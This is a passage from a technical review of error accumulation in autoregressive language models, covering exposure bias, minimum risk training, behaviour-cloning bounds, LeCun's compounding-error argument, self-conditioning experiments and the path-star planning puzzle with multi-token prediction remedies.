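Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved that this common form of minimum risk training does not maximise the expected score. The weights Q add up to one within the sample, so one candidate can gain weight only if another loses it, and translations outside the sample are ignored. Training can settle on parameters even when small changes to them would still improve the expected score.

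REINFORCE is designed to maximize the expected score, but Choshen and colleagues found that it can sharpen a model's distribution without teaching it anything. They simulated a model choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 31,000 and gave every choice the same reward, so there was nothing to learn and the updates would cancel out on average. But each update raises the probability of the token the model drew, which was usually already probable. After one update, average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

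In a second simulation, one token earned the highest reward. REINFORCE made it the most probable token within 100,000 updates only if it started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, because the model almost never sampled it.

The team then trained a real German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, while its average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When the system's top-ranked token was wrong, the correct one ranked fourth or lower about half the time. The simulations suggest that training could do little to fix those errors. Sharpening may account for some of the small improvement, and for some of the gains from the plain-probability loss on mathematics.

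*Neural Machine Translation* also reports that stronger translation systems were difficult to improve with reinforcement learning, and that in one case a higher BLEU score did not lead to better human ratings.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning works for text when the model already produces good outputs fairly often. The Reddit summarisers did so after supervised training, and they learned from a reward based on human judgements, which is harder to satisfy by matching words. The results do not show that reinforcement learning fails for text in general.

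### When log loss avoids the problem

The T² × e bound made behaviour cloning look much worse than training with an expert's corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this gap can disappear when the learner trains with log loss.

They count a whole text as wrong if the learner departs from the expert anywhere in it. Suppose first that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert have seen the same context, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the text is the same whether the learner continues the expert's text or its own. Log loss keeps this chance low because the token losses add up to the log loss on the whole text.

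If one of N possible models matches the expert exactly, and a complete text earns a score between 0 and R, then with probability 1 − δ

expert's average score − learner's average score ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the text does not appear. With a million possible models, 100,000 demonstrations and scores between 0 and 1, the learner falls short by at most 0.0014 with 95% confidence, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

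If each token earns its own score of up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with length, which is still better than quadratic growth. The result also requires that the set of possible models not grow with text length. Transformers meet this condition in that they use the same parameters at every position. A learner with separate parameters for each position would have more parameters to learn as texts got longer, and the extra factor of T would return.

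The case of an unpredictable expert is closer to language, because people do not always continue a text in the same way. With such an expert, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The guarantee still doesn't depend on the text's length if each text gets a single score between 0 and 1.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method that asks the expert for corrections can do better in every case. Corrections can still help with particular tasks. In one example, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a mistake is easy to repair at the next step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the first action, while DAgger only has to learn the repair.

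Their experiments used learners with the same network design as the expert, so a perfect match was possible. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, performance did not get noticeably worse as the task became longer. In a task closer to language, a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and it fell further behind the expert on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. That explanation is reasonable, but longer documents may also be more complex than short ones.

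### When no available model fits

Since no available model matches human text exactly, Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one available. They measure the gap between two distributions over texts by the squared Hellinger distance:

D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

If each text gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below that of the people it imitates.

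They give an example in which the best available model has a squared distance of d, but minimizing log loss selects a model whose squared distance is about T × d, up to a fixed limit. Suppose d is 0.0001 and the texts have T = 1,000 tokens. Ignoring constants, the best model's average score would be within 0.01 of the human average, while the trained model's could be about 0.3 lower. More data would not help, since the worse model has the lower log loss even when the data are unlimited.

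Changing the loss on each token can't fully solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that chooses its predictions position by position, without looking ahead, can end up with a squared distance at least proportional to T times the best available. The result also applies to some methods that use an expert's corrections.

This more general theorem has two limits. It assumes separate parameters for each position, whereas a transformer shares parameters across positions. In the example that proves it, the best model's squared distance is only 2^−T. For a 100-token text, even 100 times that value is about 10^−28, which is too small to matter. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that every token-level loss causes noticeable harm.

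Methods that judge whole texts can avoid the growth. One of them, the ρ-estimator, compares each possible model with every rival and chooses the one that does best against its strongest competitor. If a model gives a text x times the probability that its rival gives it, the text adds this penalty:

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

The penalty is 0 when the two models give a text the same probability. When the model gives the text a millionth of the other model's probability, the penalty is 0.998, and it can never exceed 1. The difference in log loss for the same text is 13.8, and that difference has no upper limit. A few texts that the model predicts very badly can therefore dominate log loss but not the ρ-estimator.

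Comparing all pairs of models in this way is impractical for a large neural network. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove nearly all of the growth, even for a much simpler family of models. Learning blocks of K tokens at a time is a compromise that reduces the factor from T to T/K. They prove this reduction for simple models with a vocabulary of only two tokens, and the computation needed rises steeply with K.

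## Testing whether errors accumulate in generated text

Theoretical bounds allow a model's errors to build up quickly, slowly or not at all over a long text, depending on the assumptions used. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the effect in real models. Much of the public argument goes back to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who claimed in 2023 that errors must ruin any sufficiently long answer.

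### LeCun's argument

An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it, as most large language models do. In LeCun's thread on the argument, e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about one chance in 23,000 of being correct. LeCun accepts that training can reduce this error rate but argues that only a different kind of model could remove the problem. He was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

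The same formula gives the length at which a model still succeeds half the time, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage, so gains that look small on short tests can make a large difference on long tasks.

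The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Error rates may also differ greatly between tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a formula with two rates, one for a few key tokens that carry most of the risk and a much lower one for the rest. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are always correct, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time.

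A model that reasons step by step can also detect and correct its own mistakes, as a commenter objected in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, models trained to reason before answering recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On the logic test LogiQA2, however, the ordinary models recovered more often.

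The assumptions can fail in the other direction too. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple case in which each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the chance of failure at every later step. If q is the chance of failure after an error-free history, the chance at step t is

q_t = q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 1% and c at 0.02, it reaches 7.1% by step 100. The formula is only an illustration, and the paper does not fit it to data.

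Feedback of this kind would not change LeCun's calculation, because he assumes that the first error ruins the answer, and all the text before that error is correct. Feedback does affect how much goes wrong after the first error and whether the model can recover. To detect it, researchers have to compare a model's predictions after correct text with those after flawed text.

### The dispute over small models

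He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested whether errors accumulate in text generated by a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue human text, its own text, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between its continuations of human text and of its own text. Even after shuffled words, the model wrote fairly good sentences, an ability they called self-recovery.

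Measuring the effect precisely requires the true probability of each next word, which nobody knows for human text. He et al. therefore replaced human text with text generated by a 16-layer model, trained a 4-layer model on it, and compared the two models' predictions. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

| Context | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
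|---|---|---|---|
| Text by the author model | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| The smaller model's own text | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.111 |
| Shuffled text by the author model | 0.159 | 0.180 | 0.184 |

The smaller model's predictions were only 1% to 3% further off after its own text than after real text, and the gap did not grow with length. Shuffling the preceding text increased the error by more than half, so self-recovery meant that the model returned to readable sentences, though its predictions remained clearly worse.

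People who rated continuations from the Wikipedia model gave similar results, scoring continuations of the model's own text about 1% lower for quality and 3% lower for consistency with the context. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test, even though it would write nonsense.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, using a measure they called excess accumulated error. They had GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings to a length of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the standard of correct prediction. The error at each position is the KL divergence from the standard's next-token distribution to GPT-2's, and the excess is

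excess = (total error in the model's own contexts − total expected from human contexts) / total expected from human contexts

If the error averages 0.5 per token in human contexts, a 500-token text should have a total error of 250. If the total in the model's own contexts is 350, the excess is 40%.

The measured excess was 39% with plain sampling, 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search. The excess grew almost in proportion to the text's length, so the total error grew almost as the square of the length.

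Perplexity, which measures prediction only in human-written contexts, was a poor indicator of error accumulation. Log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token in human-written contexts, but at only 0.40 with the error per token in contexts that GPT-2 had generated.

### Why the measures disagree

Length and decoding method account for part of the difference. He and colleagues mainly tested contexts of 20 to 60 tokens and used plain sampling. Arora and colleagues let texts run to 512 tokens and found the largest excess with greedy decoding and beam search, which often produce repetition loops. But even with plain sampling, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39%, while He and colleagues found a gap of only 1% to 3%.

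Very bad predictions also affect the two measures differently, because Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69) and KL divergence has no upper limit. A few contexts in which GPT-2 gave almost no probability to a reasonable next word could raise Arora and colleagues' KL-based total considerably but hardly change the Jensen–Shannon result.

The two studies also used different standards of correctness. He and colleagues judged their smaller model against the same model that had generated its training text. Arora and colleagues judged GPT-2, which had been trained on general web pages, against a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. A human-written Wikipedia passage gives GPT-2 a style to continue, but as GPT-2's own text replaces that passage, the style may drift towards ordinary web writing, which the measure would count as error. The judging model had not been trained on GPT-2's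 output either, so its probabilities could be unreliable in strange contexts.

A low excess also doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 gave the lowest excess, 25%, and Arora and colleagues considered its output the most coherent, but in their example of that output, General Grant is arrested at "the Battle of Camp Amish".

### Translation outside the training subject

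If unfamiliar material makes exposure bias worse, a model should make more of the resulting errors on subjects missing from its training data. Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested this in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German-to-English systems on medical text, then used them to translate computing and legal texts, film subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers checked the output for hallucinations, defined as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

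The systems hallucinated in 1% to 2% of medical translations and 33% to 35% of the others. One translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". A Koran verse warning against those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a sentence typical of medicine leaflets.

Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that translation systems gave to the correct translation and to an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the systems gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two probabilities were about the same, because the systems relied more on the English words already written than on the German source. Once a translation started wrongly, the later probabilities therefore did little to stop it from continuing that way. The pattern at later tokens was similar on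 medical text, but there the systems favored the correct opening so strongly that they seldom started wrongly.

Minimum risk training, in which a system learns from its own translations, lowered the rate of hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects from 33% to 26% in the better system. On medical text it brought no consistent improvement. Most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can explain only part of the problem. Minimum risk training also changes the training objective, which may account for some of the reduction.

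Wang and Sennrich's results help reconcile the earlier studies. A model may recover well from its own small errors on familiar material, as He and colleagues found, but poorly on unfamiliar material.

Training on generated output has also slowed drift in models of data other than language. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, studied a model trained by maximum likelihood to simulate order messages on a stock exchange. Its divergence from real trading grew 3.1-fold over 500 generated messages. After further training in which a second model scored its output for realism, the divergence grew only 2.3-fold. Continuing the ordinary pretraining with the same amount of computation did not make the simulations more realistic.

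### The running-sum experiment

People can disagree about what counts as an error in free text. Sinha and colleagues chose a task with one right answer at each step. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64) in turn, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

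The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps. Sinha and colleagues avoided counting an inherited error twice. If a model reports 60 instead of 57 and must then subtract 64, they count −4 as correct for that step because it follows from 60.

They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would stay above 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

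Models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or add two given numbers, so the arithmetic itself was not the difficulty. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and the task was harder still when they also had to look up each number.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

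When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of length alone. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, stayed almost perfect over the 100 turns. But every model, including these three, became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and greater model size did not fix it.

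The proposed explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of its context, so its own errors make further errors more likely, just as a programmer's bugs did in the Codex experiment.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less precise. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as repeating an unsuccessful search. Whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

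### Why reasoning models were unaffected

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce the most likely continuation of the context. Alternatively, the models may have handled each turn independently because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. The researchers inspected the reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers.

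Other tests in the paper support the second reason but do not rule out the first. An ordinary Gemma3 model kept going for longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns, with no change to its training. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context because they otherwise stopped reasoning after a few turns. They therefore differed from the Qwen3 reasoning models in both respects.

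Errors in the running sum may also be unusually easy to recover from, because the dictionary and all the earlier words remain in view and a model can recompute the total without using any previous answer. An author who introduces a contradiction in chapter two of a novel has no similar reference for correcting it.

Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checking made them run out of context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

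Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers when they had to answer immediately. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy.

### Separating the parts of a long task

A single accuracy figure cannot show which part of a task goes wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several parts of a 400-step ledger task separately. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, had to number the record, add two integers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The model's earlier answers stayed in the history.

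The numbering was correct in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, and errors in the additions stayed at roughly four per 1,000 steps. Only the recognition of repeated codes clearly got worse. The chance of a first error in recognizing them rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

Much of this increase came from the task becoming harder. Codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier were no more likely to be missed in the second half. But only the second half contained many repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, and the model missed 28 of these 160 repeats. It also reported new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this check included very few errors. An error rate that rises with length therefore does not prove that errors cause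 further errors.

Serval also planted a mistake by adding 10 to one record number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. This differs from self-conditioning because the planted error doesn't make new errors more likely. Each later step still correctly adds one to the previous number.

A reminder of the true number before every record returned all 20 runs to the correct numbering within two steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. Adding the reminder prevented every failure, while neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder was much less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one after their first error, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later failed again. In practice, another program would need access to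 the correct number to supply the reminders.

### Models in 2026

Recent models still succeed less often on longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides computer tasks into segments that a model has to pass in order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six segments in 47% of its runs. GLM-5.3-Flash passed an average of 74% and completed all six in 16%. These figures match LeCun's formula but do not test his assumptions, because the average is a geometric mean. Its sixth power equals the share of runs that pass all six segments, even if the pass rate varies between segments.

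The software around a model also affects how much its performance declines over longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but it declined much less when the model worked through OpenAI's Codex command-line tool.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more directly whether errors lead to further errors. Its benchmark covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In this test, a model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A pairs with T, and C with G), so a mistake in one place doesn't change the correct answer anywhere else.

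The researchers corrupted correct letters or repaired wrong ones in a model's partial answer, then had it generate the next letter again. Corruption made the next letter less likely to be correct. Repair made it more likely to be correct, but the effect was smaller. Errors throughout the answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Length also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that effect had appeared by the 67th letter. Self-conditioning therefore occurs within a single answer as well as across the turns of a conversation.

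Reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, and performance fell by 10% to 20%. The new solutions tended to contain errors with a similar structure, even when the model had recognised that the earlier attempt was wrong. A failed attempt supplies a line of reasoning to follow, whereas the planted history in the running-sum test contained only wrong totals. This could explain why Qwen3's reasoning models were unaffected in that test.

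Errors can also spread within one piece of reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes models reusing a wrong value several times and then making "fake corrections", which change the wording but keep the wrong value.

Models differ in how well their accuracy on a puzzle predicts their accuracy on it after earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier errors in the conversation. Across puzzles, the correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so its accuracy without the errors was a poor guide to its accuracy with them. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results depended more on the puzzle itself.

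Deleting mistakes from a model's history works for the running sum, but an agent's mistakes can also change files or bookings, which remain wrong after the text has been cleaned. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 cases in which an agent filling in a plan had saved a wrong entry. They edited the history, left the plan unchanged and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The table shows how many of the next two or three entries that still needed work ended up correct.

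| History given to the new model | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |
| Unedited, with an uninformative note | 51% |
| Unedited, with a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value but also made the entry look finished. The helpful note came in a user message, so the models may have given it more weight. Most runs used all 24 steps allowed, so some models might have corrected more entries with more steps.

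## A path-finding puzzle that next-token training fails to learn

LeCun assumes that a model predicts each token well and considers what happens when small errors add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, question that assumption. They designed a simple path-finding puzzle on which models trained with teacher forcing do no better than chance at the first step, even on new puzzles of the same kind they trained on.

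### The puzzle

A path-star graph has a central node and several arms of equal length. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms and node 4 at the centre:

```
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
```

The model receives the links in random order (for example 5→10, 4→8, 1→3, 2→7, 4→9, 10→6, 4→5, 9→1, 8→2), the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, but not this drawing. If the goal is 7, the model has to write 4, 8, 2, 7.

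The only choice is the step from 4, which could lead to 8, 5 or 9, because each node after that has only one outgoing link. An easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal, 7. The link to 7 comes from 2, and the link to 2 comes from 8, so the first step must be 8. But the model has to write 8 first, so it must trace the path back from the goal before it writes anything. Cao and Vempala's prime-factor sentence has the same structure, except that its hidden calculation is hard rather than easy.

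### Why training does not teach the first step

Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct 8 when it learns to predict 2, and the correct 2 when it learns to predict 7. It can get both right by finding the link that starts with the previous node, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

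Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step still provides a useful training signal. A model that splits its probability evenly among the three arms has a log loss of log 3, or 1.10, on the first step and almost none on the other two. Its average loss over the three steps is 0.37, a perplexity of about 1.4, but it writes the correct path only a third of the time.

To do better, the model has to learn several look-ups at once, because a single wrong look-up leads the search to an unrelated node and makes the prediction no better than a guess. If each look-up has ten candidate operations, two look-ups allow 100 combinations and ten allow 10 billion, and getting some of the look-ups right gives no hint as to which combination is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions of this kind, learning from the first step alone takes time exponential in the number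 of look-ups.

A model that fitted the data perfectly would solve the puzzle, and Frydenlund proves that a standard transformer can represent a solution. A model that plans correctly would therefore have the lowest log loss, but training does not find such a model.

### Results and two remedies

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used two transformers (GPT-2 Large and a small one trained from scratch) and Mamba, a different architecture that processes text in order and keeps a running summary. The table shows the percentage of paths that were entirely correct. Path length counts every node, including the centre.

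| Graph | Chance | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, reversed answer | Mamba, reversed answer | GPT-2 Large, earlier steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 99.9 | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
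| 20 arms, length 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, both architectures did no better than chance. To check that the shortcut was responsible, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first node. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed the arm starting at that node to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

This failure is different from exposure bias because the model's first choice is already a guess, made after seeing only the puzzle. When given the correct first node, the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes almost perfectly, so errors hardly accumulated.

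Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that software for checking and backtracking can help a model whose errors accumulate, but not one that never learned to plan. Checking would help on this puzzle, because with five arms, ten random attempts include a correct path 89% of the time. But on a puzzle with ten two-way choices in a row, a random attempt would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

One remedy is to train the model to write the answer backwards. The only link back from 7 goes to 2, and the only link back from 2 goes to 8, so no step requires a choice. This works well but requires developers to know in advance which order makes a task easy.

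The other remedy, teacherless training, replaces the true path nodes in the model's input with identical placeholders, so the model has to predict every node from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 Large solved four of six graph shapes this way. On one five-arm graph, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it had learned to work backwards. The small transformer solved only the easiest shape, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the models could not fit even the training data.

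### What makes the puzzle hard

GPT-2 Large still guessed when Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the shortcut by training it to predict only the first node. The shortcut is harmful because it lets the model predict the rest of the path without planning, when training on those later nodes could have helped it learn to choose the first one.

Frydenlund showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) that several small changes make the puzzle learnable with ordinary next-token training. One is to choose the goal from anywhere along the arm. In the example, a goal of 8 requires no look-up, a goal of 2 requires one and a goal of 7 requires two, so the model can learn the procedure in stages. Another is to replace some of the true path nodes with random ones during training, much as in scheduled sampling, so that the model can no longer rely on the previous node and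 has to learn connections across several links.

Frydenlund argues that these changes all supply easier versions of the same problem. Some of them work even though the shortcut remains fully available, so the shortcut alone does not prevent learning. But every method became unreliable as the graphs grew.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested models without easier versions of the puzzle. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first step. A small transformer beat chance with three nodes after the centre but not with four, the shortest arm length that Bachmann and Nagarajan had tried. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off and worked examples in its prompt, managed seven.

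Increasing model size therefore helped only slowly. Models also failed when trained directly on graphs six, seven or eight nodes deep. Some models trained on shallower graphs could handle those depths, so discovering the backward search was harder than carrying it out.

The result also depends on whether the model gets a new graph in each prompt or memorises one fixed graph during training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had models memorise the links of a fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes. After training on 75% of the paths, the models predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, even when trained only on that step. Nodes on the same arm had developed similar internal representations, so a model could pick the first node most similar to the goal without tracing the links between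 them.

### Training to predict several tokens

Multi-token prediction adds extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. With k outputs, the loss at each position is

loss = −(1/k) × [log P₁(next token) + … + log P_k(token k places ahead)]

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of multi-token prediction in which every output uses only the true text up to that position. One extra output was enough to reach 100% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes, while next-token training stayed at 50%. The models still generated one token at a time, using only the first output.

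Huang and colleagues explain this with a graph that has a single node between the centre and the goal. The token two places ahead is then the goal, which the model can copy from the question. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, learning to copy the goal trains the first layer to locate it, and the second layer can then find the node that leads there.

The method also improved accuracy on 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with one output to 87.5% with seven. The gain was smaller on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target: accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9%.

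Multi-token prediction did less well in other tests. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token models failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model that also learned the order of upcoming tokens succeeded. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own future internal state solved every graph shape tested. The same paper reports that multi-token methods made next-token prediction worse on a collection of short stories.

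Diffusion language models start with masked text and fill it in over several steps. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), they reached near-perfect accuracy on a five-arm graph, but their training was unstable.

### Creative tasks

Some tasks need a plan but have no single right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question, although the word comes last.

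In the simplest version, a model writes two siblings followed by the parent they share. The natural method is to choose the parent first. Under teacher forcing, however, the model can infer the parent from the two siblings, and it has to learn separately which siblings go together. With 100 parents that have 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent–child links to learn but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

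Nagarajan and colleagues counted how many outputs were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. For Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, adding teacherless training raised this number nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks, mainly because the model copied fewer training examples. A small transformer gained much less or nothing. Next-token training did not fail completely on these tasks, and they expect the gap to shrink with more data.

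### Multi-token prediction in production models

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues applied the method to larger models in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). The benefit grew with model size, and their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on the programming test HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, another programming test, than comparable next-token models.

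Developers now use the extra predictions largely for speed. The model drafts a few tokens ahead, checks them all in one pass and keeps those that agree with its ordinary predictions. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that 85% to 90% of second-token predictions were accepted, which gives nearly 1.9 tokens per pass, and that measured generation speed rose to 1.8 times the original. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that other model families, including GLM, MiMo and Qwen3-Next, have adopted DeepSeek's design.

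These speed gains are not evidence of better planning. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes adding the method to finished Google models without changing their parameters, so the main model learns nothing from it. Unlike the design Huang and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's gives its extra module the true intermediate token during training. On the path-finding puzzle, that token would make the shortcut available again.

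Training the drafting module on true tokens also causes exposure bias. *AngelSpec* (2026) found that the main model accepted the second and third drafted tokens much less often than the first, because the module had to predict them from its own earlier tokens instead of true ones. The fix was to train the module on its own predictions.

### Ordinary text and reasoning models

Nobody has shown that this failure occurs in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it affects fiction. In their example, a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to be a double agent. A model can predict this revelation from the events before it, so it may never learn to plan the betrayal with the revelation in mind. They did not test this idea, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text generation.

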